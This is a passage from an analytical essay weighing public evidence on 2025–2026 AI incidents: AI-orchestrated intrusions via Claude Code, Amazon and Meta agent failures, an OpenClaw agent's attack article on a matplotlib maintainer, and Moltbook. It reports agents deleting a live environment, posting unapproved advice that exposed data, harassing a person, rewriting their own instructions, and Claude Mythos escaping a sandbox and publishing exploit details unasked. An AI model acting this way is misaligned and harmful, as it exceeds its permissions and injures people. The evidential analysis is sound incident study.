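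| Mechanism | A custom framework directed Claude Code, which ran standard tools | Fairly well in outline. Anthropic saw Claude's side of it and had to infer the rest |
| Cause | The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work | Plausible, but Anthropic doesn't explain why its other safeguards took so long to react |
| Extent | Roughly 30 targets and a handful of successes | The targets could come from the logs. The successes need evidence from victims |
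| Actor and motive | A Chinese state-sponsored group, spying | On trust. Anthropic published no grounds |

The attribution to China is the weakest of these claims, and Anthropic has worded it inconsistently. Anthropic states it as fact in the full report, but in the post it "assesses" the attribution "with high confidence". In its September 2026 report, it refers back to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may only be house style, because Anthropic uses "suspected" for other groups as well. Still, anyone who repeats the unqualified attribution from 2025 is claiming more than Anthropic did in its more recent report.

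Unlike the report on GTG-1002, the 2026 report also gives evidence for attribution that a reader can dispute. For a Chinese-speaking group that it calls GTG-10007, Anthropic gave a likely city, Changsha, and said that two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a named Chinese security company. For the Russian group, it cited public reporting that linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group other investigators already knew. A reader could object, for instance, that studying in Changsha does not prove that someone works for the state.

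In 2025 Anthropic described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, which readers might take as a sign that a government was behind it. Ten months later it wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was behind an operation, because AI now gives individuals abilities that only well-funded teams used to have. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its original judgement about who was responsible depended on sophistication.

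### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

The most widely repeated figure in the report is Claude's share of the work, which Anthropic describes differently in different places. According to the full report, Claude did 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" or "tactical work", while people supplied 10 to 20% of "total effort". According to the post, Claude performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". These can't all be the same quantity, because a campaign includes strategy as well as tactical work.

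None of the phrases names a unit, and the answer depends heavily on the unit. Anthropic gives two worked examples with times. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time is its own time divided by the total:

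lowest share = 60 / (60 + 10) = 86%

highest share = 240 / (240 + 2) = 99%

The database example gives the same range after rounding. Other units give very different results.

| Unit of work | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Clock time in Anthropic's two examples | 86 to 99% |
| Number of actions, with thousands of requests by Claude against four to six human decisions per campaign | over 99% |
| Decisions to escalate an attack | close to zero, since people approved them |
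| Hours of labour, including the building of the framework | unknown |

Testing a claim requires knowing what finding would contradict it. Suppose an investigator obtained every log and calculated that Claude had done 97% of the work by time, or 40% by labour. Neither result would contradict Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90%, because Anthropic could reply that it had meant a different measure. More access would not help, because the estimate doesn't specify what the percentage measures. An analyst can report the estimate but can't say whether it is right.

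Another difficulty with "total effort" is that Anthropic, as it acknowledges, can see only the use of Claude. It cannot see the hours that people spent writing the framework, working by hand or using another company's model. If Claude ran for 100 hours and people spent ten hours on approvals that Anthropic could see, Claude's share would be 91%. If people also worked 90 hours that Anthropic could not see, the share would fall to 50%. Dividing the effort between people and Claude also leaves out ordinary software, though the framework's own code tracked each attack and moved it from phase to phase.

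Anthropic argues that the speed of the operation "proves" that the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is good evidence of automation, since a person couldn't type each one that fast. But a simple script that fed Claude a fixed list of instructions could produce the same rate, so the speed is almost no evidence of whether Claude or the script's author was deciding what to do next.

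Anthropic could have made the claim testable by reporting a number, such as how many of the instructions Claude received came from a person, or how many intrusions Claude took from the first scan to the request for approval without human input. Anyone who later obtained the logs could check that number.

### What later evidence adds

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques that security teams use as a common reference, now has an entry for the campaign. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists more than 20 techniques and attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group. It follows Anthropic's account closely, and nearly all of it carries a single citation, so it shares an origin with the report and adds no independent support. It does answer one of djnn's complaints, since it shows that Anthropic had given enough detail for somebody to classify the techniques.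 It also slightly distorts Anthropic's account by listing the group's servers as compromised infrastructure, which means machines taken over from somebody else. Anthropic had said only that the servers were dedicated to penetration testing.

In 2026, evidence that didn't come from a developer appeared, though it concerned other attackers. The owner of a server discovered that an intruder was using it to launch attacks, copied the intruder's working directory and gave the copy to the research group OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Because the agents ran on the server, the logs included the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning text. The logs documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. Across all the sessions, they recorded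 ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex.

This attacker was an individual, not a government team. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave vague instructions and left Claude to work out the details. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name, and revealed his home internet address. The researchers concluded from this and other evidence that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. They found nothing in the logs confirming that he made any money.

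The OALABS find partly answers sceptics of the GTG-1002 report who thought that Claude could not do this kind of work. The answer is only partial because the attacker was using Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026, while GTG-1002 was active in September 2025. The find also weakens any argument that a campaign's scale points to a state sponsor, because one unskilled man broke into more companies than the "handful" that Anthropic validated for the hackers it described as state-sponsored.

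Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, had a broader sample, drawn from the prompt logs that applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on the machines where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online. Talos found people with widely varying skill using AI to write malicious software, run fraud and search for flaws. One toolkit, Hephaestus, could take an operation from the first survey of a target to a lasting foothold without human action, and its operators had succeeded in a series of break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia. This evidence and OpenAI's July 2026 disclosures about its own agents make it easier to believe that GTG-1002's operation was highly autonomous.

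Talos is careful about what it concludes from the logs. It could confirm that a man who ran a bulk-mail operation had a model draft a set of campaign emails, but not that anyone sent them. Another operator had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. He used AI all over his server, but none of the recovered conversations connected it directly to the mining tools. Because he wrote almost entirely in colloquial Turkish, Talos inferred that he was a Turkish speaker and, with lower confidence, that he was based in Türkiye, but it warned that language alone can't establish nationality or location. Anthropic published less evidence than this when it attributed a campaign to a government.

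These finds make reports like Anthropic's more likely to be true in general, so a reader who doubted this one mainly because the attack sounded impossible has less reason to doubt it. The finds don't confirm this campaign, its targets or its connection to China, because criminals elsewhere would have left the same logs whether or not GTG-1002 was working for the Chinese state.

Anthropic may not have held the only logs of the campaign, because Claude Code also leaves a record on the machine where it runs. If somebody recovered such a record from one of GTG-1002's servers, outsiders could compare it with Anthropic's account of the targets and count how often a person intervened. They might still not learn who was paying the operators.

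## Failures inside Amazon and Meta: relying on journalism and unnamed sources

Unlike Anthropic, Amazon and Meta did not announce their failures. Employees described them to reporters or leaked internal documents, and the companies then disputed parts of the reporting. An outsider can compare the account of unnamed employees with that of a company defending itself.

### The December interruption

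Late on 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division. The main outage, in mid-December 2025, lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's account of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an AWS system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

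The next day Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error" and misconfigured access controls, "not AI as the story claims". GeekWire pointed out that the original story had already included the user-error defence, so the two accounts conflict less than the rebuttal suggests. Amazon's spokespeople also conceded more to reporters than the company did in its post. In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs quotes one who said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", and reports Amazon's explanation that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A Reuters story carried by The Standard adds that the interruption hit one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

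| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system that customers use to explore their AWS costs | The same system, Cost Explorer |
| Where | Parts of mainland China | One of 39 regions worldwide, in mainland China |
| How long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| AI involvement | Engineers let Kiro make the changes | AI tools were involved, by coincidence |
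| Kiro's decision | To delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Human control | Nobody intervened while the agent worked | The engineer's permissions were too broad |

The accounts conflict only on how long the interruption lasted, and Amazon gave no figure. It may have called the interruption brief because Cost Explorer only shows customers what they are spending, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. For the same reasons, outsiders would probably never have heard of the failure without the leak.

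### Two necessary conditions

The remaining dispute is over the word "cause". One way to test a proposed cause is to ask whether the outage would still have happened without it, if everything else had been the same. If not, the proposed cause was a necessary condition.

Amazon has a good case that the permissions were a cause of the outage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default. With narrower permissions, the agent would have had to ask before deleting anything, or the system would have refused. The outage could then have happened only if somebody had approved the deletion.

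The agent's part in the outage is harder to judge. Amazon argues that "the same issue" could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true of the misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was using), but the role did not delete anything by itself. An engineer repairing a live system by hand would probably have tried something less drastic first. If so, the outage also depended on Kiro's decision.

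| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro decides to delete the environment | Outage | No outage, unless somebody approves the deletion |
| An engineer makes a smaller change by hand | No outage | No outage |

If the table is right, both factors were necessary and neither was enough alone, so "User error, not AI" and "AI caused the outage" each leave out one of them. But the bottom row is an assumption. If the team normally rebuilt the environment to fix problems of this kind, an engineer might have done the same thing as Kiro, and the agent would have made no difference. Outsiders can't rule this out because neither Amazon nor the press accounts describe the problem Kiro was trying to fix or the instructions it had.

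People often choose which necessary condition to call "the cause" based on what they want to fix or whom they want to blame. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, but an independent engineer also stressed them. Kyler Middleton, quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, said engineers shouldn't have that much access to live systems without peer review, whether or not AI is involved. A customer deciding whether to use Kiro would also care about the agent's decision, because companies often get permissions wrong, and an agent that deletes a live system when they do is dangerous.

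Amazon's repairs are weak evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would restrain a careless person as much as an AI agent. Jacobs reports that it also gave staff more training in using AI tools, which suggests it thought the way engineers used the tools mattered too. But Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so it might have offered the training anyway.

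### The other outage and a narrow denial

The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage. According to Jacobs, three employees said that Q Developer, a chatbot that helps Amazon's engineers write code, had contributed to it. Amazon replied in its post that the claim of "a second event" affecting AWS was "entirely false".

GeekWire noted that, according to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident and said that it did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service". After GeekWire published its article, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the event happened elsewhere within Amazon. Anyone who read only the post would conclude that there had been no second event.

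The denial can therefore be true without refuting the newspaper's more important claim, that an AI tool had played a part in another disruption at Amazon. If the spokesperson was right, the newspaper made a real error by naming the wrong division. It helps to split a report into its separate claims before reading the denial. Here Amazon acknowledged an incident, denied that it happened in AWS or affected customers, and did not address the role of Q Developer.

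Readers can just as easily read too much into what a company leaves out. Amazon's rebuttal mentions Kiro only in the title and doesn't admit that Kiro caused a disruption, but a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, claimed that it does and called the rebuttal a "non-denial denial". Amazon comes closer to an admission in its remark about coincidence, but concedes only that AI tools were involved.

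### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. During the worst, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. The evidence for at least one outage does not depend on a leak, because more than 22,000 users reported trouble to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

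The Financial Times then obtained internal documents for a meeting about the outages. The documents described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, quotes another line from them about generative AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

Amazon replied with another post, which *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. The post said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved AI tools. In that one, Amazon said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

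Much of this is compatible with the leaked papers. Amazon was counting outages from a single week, while the trend in the document went back to the third quarter of the previous year, according to Roytburg. "Gen-AI assisted changes" is also a broader category than AI-written code, since it would include changes a person writes on a chatbot's advice.

Amazon also said that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have. That is hard to reconcile with its own description. The engineer could not have followed the advice without receiving it, so the advice looks like a necessary condition, as does the missing safeguard. How much the tool mattered depends on the wiki page. If the page itself gave the wrong instruction, an engineer who read it directly would have made the same mistake. The tool mattered more if it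 drew a bad conclusion from a page that was merely old. The word "inferred" could describe either case. Amazon doesn't identify which outage this was, so it would be a mistake to assume it was the six-hour one, which the company had blamed on "a software code deployment".

Somebody removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg's source for this is the Financial Times, which saw both versions. A later story, Fortune (2026), credits CNBC and reports that both outlets had viewed the documents. Having two newsrooms as sources makes it very likely that the reference existed, but it doesn't make the reference's diagnosis more reliable, because both were reading one company's internal papers.

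The deletion is poor evidence of a cover-up. Amazon's staff might have removed an embarrassing truth, especially after the February story, or a mistaken diagnosis. If both are about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The original wording is better evidence, because its author was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent a problem with the company's own tools.

The accounts do conflict on whether senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg relays a report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, told staff that this approval would be required. Amazon says there is no such requirement. Treadwell may have announced a plan that Amazon then dropped. Amazon may also have chosen rules that apply to everyone's changes, since The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes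 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary controls on about 335 critical retail systems. Without the email or the final policy, an analyst should record the point as disputed, though Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports the extra senior reviews as fact.

Small changes of this kind are common when outlets repeat each other. For example, The Standard put both AWS outages in December, whereas GeekWire and Jacobs say only that they happened within recent months. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims in March, but Amazon doesn't list them. Anyone who cites the story should check the current version and note the date.

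### Wrong advice at Meta

The failure at Meta was also reported in March 2026. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* summarizes reports by The Information and The Verge, which drew on company communications and an incident report. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers could reach sensitive company and user data that they were not authorized to see.

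A Meta spokesperson discussed the incident with The Verge. This was a statement against interest, like Google's confirmation to reporters of the Gemini intrusions, and it leaves little doubt that the incident happened. Details such as the duration and the missing approval rest on the leaked material. The severity level apparently does too, as Landymore gives it as SEV1 without attributing it to the spokesperson. SEV1 is the second-highest level at Meta, whereas Roytburg describes Amazon's "Sev 1" as the most severe, so the labels don't show that the two companies had equally serious failures.

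Meta's denials were narrow too. The spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", which could be true even if the wrong people had access to it. The spokesperson also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response". That may be accurate, but it does not contradict the report that the agent posted the response without permission.

According to Meta, the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or done other checks. That is plausible, but the exposure probably would not have happened without the wrong advice either. Meta's case therefore has two necessary conditions, as Amazon's December outage probably did, but the remedies differ. Amazon could have prevented its outage by restricting what Kiro could change. The same restriction on Meta's agent would not have helped, because a person made the change. Requiring approval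 before the agent posted might have helped, but only if the engineer who had asked the question would have spotted the error.

### Weighing unnamed sources

The Financial Times' four sources on the December outage may all have got their information from the same document. The Decoder mentions that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem, a written review of what went wrong. The postmortem would still be a good source, since Amazon staff with access to the records would have written it.

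A source "familiar with the matter" could be an engineer who watched Kiro work or a manager who heard about it secondhand. Direct knowledge matters most for claims about how the failure happened, such as what the agent decided and whether anyone approved it. A quotation as specific as "delete and recreate the environment" suggests that someone had seen a log or a written review, but a memorable phrase can also spread by word of mouth.

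The sources' motives matter as much as the company's. Jacobs reports that some Amazon employees were sceptical of the push to use AI, so they may have been inclined to blame the tools. But one senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Someone who only wanted to damage Amazon is unlikely to have volunteered that the outages were small, which was also the company's position. "Foreseeable" is an opinion, and so is weaker evidence than a statement about what Kiro did.

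When a company answers a report in detail, the claims it doesn't deny become somewhat more credible. TechTarget noted that Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. In the same post, Amazon called another claim "entirely false", so it would probably have denied this one too if it could. If the probability that Amazon would stay silent on the deletion is 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 3.2, and a reader who was 70% confident in the claim should become about 88% confident.

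The figure is 0.3 because Amazon may have preferred not to discuss the details of an internal failure, even if the newspaper got them wrong.

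## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026: telling a machine from a person

At Amazon and Meta, staff with access to internal records could say what the agents had done. In February 2026, an article attacking a programmer appeared on a blog under an AI agent's name, and for about a week nobody admitted to running the agent. Outsiders had to work out from the agent's public activity whether it had acted on its own or on a person's instructions.

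The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a pull request meant to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts, that he closed the pull request because the project wants a human involved in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The account responded with a 1,100-word article about him. In a follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), it listed its next steps, including watching whether he "doubles down".

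On 12 February Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, a sign of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine. A scheduler wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of tasks. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

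Shambaugh asked readers for statistics on the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to collect them. Shambaugh published the exported GitHub data for others to download in his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

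Activity at that pace for 59 hours is good evidence of automation, meaning that software carried out the steps without a person performing each one, because hardly anyone could keep it up. But the dispute was about whether the agent was autonomous, in the sense that nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh. An operator could have typed a one-line order at any point, and the GitHub data would look the same, because they don't include messages between the operator and the agent. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

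Suppose an analyst starts with equal probabilities for three explanations: the agent acted alone, a person directed it, or a person ran the account by hand. If the 59-hour stretch has a probability of 0.5 under each of the first two and 0.01 under the third, the updated probabilities are 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. The data nearly rule out a person working by hand but don't change the odds between an independent agent and a directed one.

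A person could also have taken over a mostly automated account for a single article. Shambaugh counters that the account researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could. *Two Hours of War* also mentions saving a post in two folders because of confusion over the website's layout, which fits an agent handling its own uploads. Both details make it more likely that software produced the article, but they don't make it more likely that the software acted unprompted.

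The time-of-day plot, in which a nightly gap might reveal when an operator slept and so roughly where they lived, was less useful. Much of the account's activity consisted of replies, and Shambaugh concluded that the plot probably showed when American users were awake. An agent that answered Americans at once would be busiest during the American day wherever its operator lived. A better test would use only actions the agent started itself, such as opening pull requests.

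Writing style is weak evidence too. Shambaugh pointed to the dashes, bold type, lists and unvarying tone of the agent's posts. These suggest a language model wrote the text, but a model would write in the same style if a person had told it to write the article.

### The operator's account

About six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes their explanation at length in his fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. They told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog often and manage its own reminders. Most of their messages were short, and when the agent reported someone's comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond,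 dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. One of the denials, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say", where the context calls for "did not". This is probably a slip, but it is in the most important sentence of the testimony, so anyone quoting it should keep the wording and note the likely error.

Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account, and the operator showed similar control by posting to the agent's blog. But control of the blog is not evidence that the story posted there is true. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one participant objected that someone who stays anonymous has not really come forward.

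Anonymity also weakens the operator's admissions as statements against interest, since an unnamed person loses very little by admitting to careless supervision. An operator who had ordered the attack would have had a strong reason to deny it. If the probability of a denial is 0.95 when the operator did not order the attack and 0.8 when the operator did, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the denial raises a reader's probability that it is true from 50% to only 54%.

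The testimony supports some of the earlier inferences better than others.

| Earlier inference | The operator's account | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent ran the account | Agrees | The 59 hours of activity |
| Nobody ordered the attack | Agrees | A comment by the agent |
| SOUL.md described a scientific coder and encouraged strong opinions | Agrees, with a copy of the file | Another copy on the agent's blog, without the last few lines |
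| The agent had rewritten its own SOUL.md | The operator didn't know when two combative lines had appeared | None, since the file's history is missing |

Shambaugh had guessed at the contents of SOUL.md in his second post, before the operator appeared. The match between his guess and the file is weak support, because the guess was public and an operator who wanted to invent a file could have copied it. The agent's comment is weak support as well. The agent claimed that guidance about arguing with maintainers had come only after the incident, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself. It mentioned an instruction to "not waste tokens arguing", whereas the operator said that their only response to the criticism had been "you should act more professional". The operator may have given the other instruction later or forgotten it, or the agent may have made it up.

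### What SOUL.md can show

A published configuration file can be much stronger evidence than style or timing, because it shows what an agent's standing instructions were. The file that the operator released describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and its "Only Real Rule" begins "Don't be an asshole". If the file is genuine, it makes a combative reply easier to understand and rules out an explicit standing order to retaliate.

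The only evidence that the file is genuine comes from the operator, who controlled the sources of both public copies. A dated edit history, like the one GitHub kept for Grok's published prompts, would have shown whether the file existed in this form before the article and who had added which lines. It would not have revealed a one-off order, which would appear only in the agent's transcripts. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator has deleted the virtual machine and the server. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept some of the exchanges for a while, but none would have had the whole record because the operator switched between their models.

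Shambaugh set three hypotheses against each other and gave odds for each.

| Hypothesis | Odds | Some of the evidence he listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction, review or approval | 75% | Unbroken activity, speed, machine-like prose, the operator's denial, a later apology by the agent |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An unverifiable witness, no logs beyond GitHub, the six-day wait |
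| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No known precedent for such an attack, and reports of people posing as agents elsewhere |

Most of the evidence for his favoured hypothesis counts against a person posing as an agent and doesn't bear on whether the operator ordered the attack. On that question, he relies on the testimony and on arguments about motive. He thinks the apology and the lack of further attacks don't fit a prankster, but a prankster alarmed by the reaction might have behaved the same way. He also takes the article staying up as a sign that no operator was present, but by the operator's own account, they were reading the agent's messages and replying.

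Shambaugh's 75% for autonomy includes both the case where the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md and the case where the agent made the file combative through its own edits, and he doesn't say how likely each is. In his second post, he had counted an instruction in SOUL.md to retaliate as human prompting. "Don't stand down" is close to such an instruction, and a reader who counted the first case as human prompting would put autonomy much lower than 75%. The summary above each of his posts is less careful than his odds and states as fact that the agent acted "autonomously". Schneier's post reproduced the summary without the odds.

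Other agents' behaviour gives a rough base rate for how often agents act by themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw agents in its experiments rarely acted unprompted and asked for instructions even when told to be autonomous. This counts somewhat against the idea that the agent decided to retaliate by itself, but it also fits the operator's story, in which the agent kept asking and the operator kept telling it to decide. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. That makes the behaviour less surprising, though it is again unclear who prompted the posts.

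Autonomy remains the most likely explanation, but the public record can't support a figure as precise as 75%. Shambaugh thought that whether a person directed the agent mattered less than people supposed, since easy, untraceable harassment is a problem either way. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If a person ordered the attack, the problem is finding them, but otherwise it includes agents whose owners never intended any harm.

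### Moltbook: posts that nobody could attribute

The record that would have shown whether a person or a machine wrote the matplotlib article probably existed until the operator deleted it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, never created such a record for its posts. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, and their posts about consciousness, a crustacean religion and humanity becoming obsolete drew worldwide attention.

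Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* how the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database exposed about 1.5 million keys, the credentials agents used to post, and showed that roughly 17,000 people owned all the agents. Ian Ahl of Permiso Security, quoted by iAfrica, said that for a time "you could grab any token you wanted and pretend to be another agent".

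A key identifies an account but not who is using it. Moltbook's logs would look the same whether a post came from the agent, its owner or a stranger with a copied key, so even full access to them would not have identified the author. An owner who kept transcripts might have been able to show that an agent wrote a particular post, but nobody could have done this for the whole site.

### Estimating human involvement from posting times

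Li tried to estimate human involvement across the site from the times of 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. The idea is that OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes an agent at regular intervals, while people prompt their agents whenever they like. For every account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

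Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average, but their coefficient is about 1.4. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

| Li's class | Accounts | Share of classifiable accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
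| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Shambaugh cited this study as showing that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. The figure is actually the share of classifiable accounts that the study labeled "human-influenced", a category that includes real agents whose owners sometimes prompt them.

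The method assumes that an agent left alone posts regularly, but the heartbeat only makes it check the site, and it may not post each time. If an agent posts at each check with a fixed probability p, independently of the other checks, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, which Li would class as unclear. An agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

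Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, calculated the same statistic and drew the opposite conclusion. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular. They judged these accounts to be clearly automated because they acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they show that irregular timing need not come from a person. They also give the default heartbeat as 30 minutes, while Li gives at least four hours. Repairs can disturb the timing too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that the researchers restarted failed sessions of their own Moltbook agents by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, so a person changed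 the schedule without telling the agents what to write.

Li had no set of accounts known to be autonomous or human-run, so he or she relied mainly on a shutdown that followed the breach. When the site came back, owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall by Li's figure. Li took this to confirm that people were running the irregular accounts. But the autonomous share also rose, from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, which Li attributed to heartbeat-driven agents not needing manual reconnection. The two figures cover different periods and may both be right, but the explanations contradict each other.

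The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for 20 gaps and then had one 48-hour gap because the site was down, its coefficient would be about 1.5, and Li would class it as human-influenced. Every account that posted before the shutdown and returned straight after it would have such a gap. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing this one. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), which also looked for a heartbeat rhythm on Moltbook, avoided the problem by testing only the longest unbroken stretch of its data.

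Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. *Fast Response or Silence* has a 41.7-hour gap in its own data, so Li's 44-hour figure is probably right and one of the times is probably wrong. Li finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and acknowledges that errors may remain.

Li's best-known conclusion is that the viral stories about conscious or hostile machines were "overwhelmingly human-driven". None of the six themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were clearly autonomous. If the six originators were drawn at random from those accounts, there would be about a 37% chance (0.847⁶) that none was clearly autonomous. Li also treated a sharp fall in a theme after the restart as a sign that humans had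 seeded it, but interest in a novelty may fade anyway.

Timing was much better evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of Li's data. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent accounts would hardly ever comment that close together, so a common script is very likely. It is less clear who ran the script. Li first inferred a single operator, then found that the comments varied more than usual and allowed for several operators.

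The Moltbook study *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that the accounts were non-human, so it limited its findings to text that its scoring rules flagged as agent-like, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

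## The Claude Mythos sandbox escape, April 2026: inferring a flaw from a system's design

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox during a test. The disclosure identified who or what was responsible, which people had to work out for themselves in the case of the matplotlib article. But Anthropic did not reveal how the model escaped, and some outsiders tried to infer this from how engineers build sandboxes and how sandboxes usually fail.

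### What Anthropic published

The main account of the escape is a single paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 240 pages on Mythos's abilities and safety tests. A simulated user, apparently another AI model, told Mythos to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a small number of predetermined services. Mythos gained broad internet access through what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" and emailed the researcher, who wasn't expecting the message.

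The simulated user had asked Mythos to escape and to send the message. Mythos then, without being asked, posted details of the exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic adds that the computer was separate from the system running the model, and that Mythos did not show it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any internal Anthropic system.

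The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) counts the unrequested posting as an incident, but not the escape or the email. It dates the incident to 7 April, the day Anthropic published its report. The test happened earlier, on a date Anthropic didn't give.

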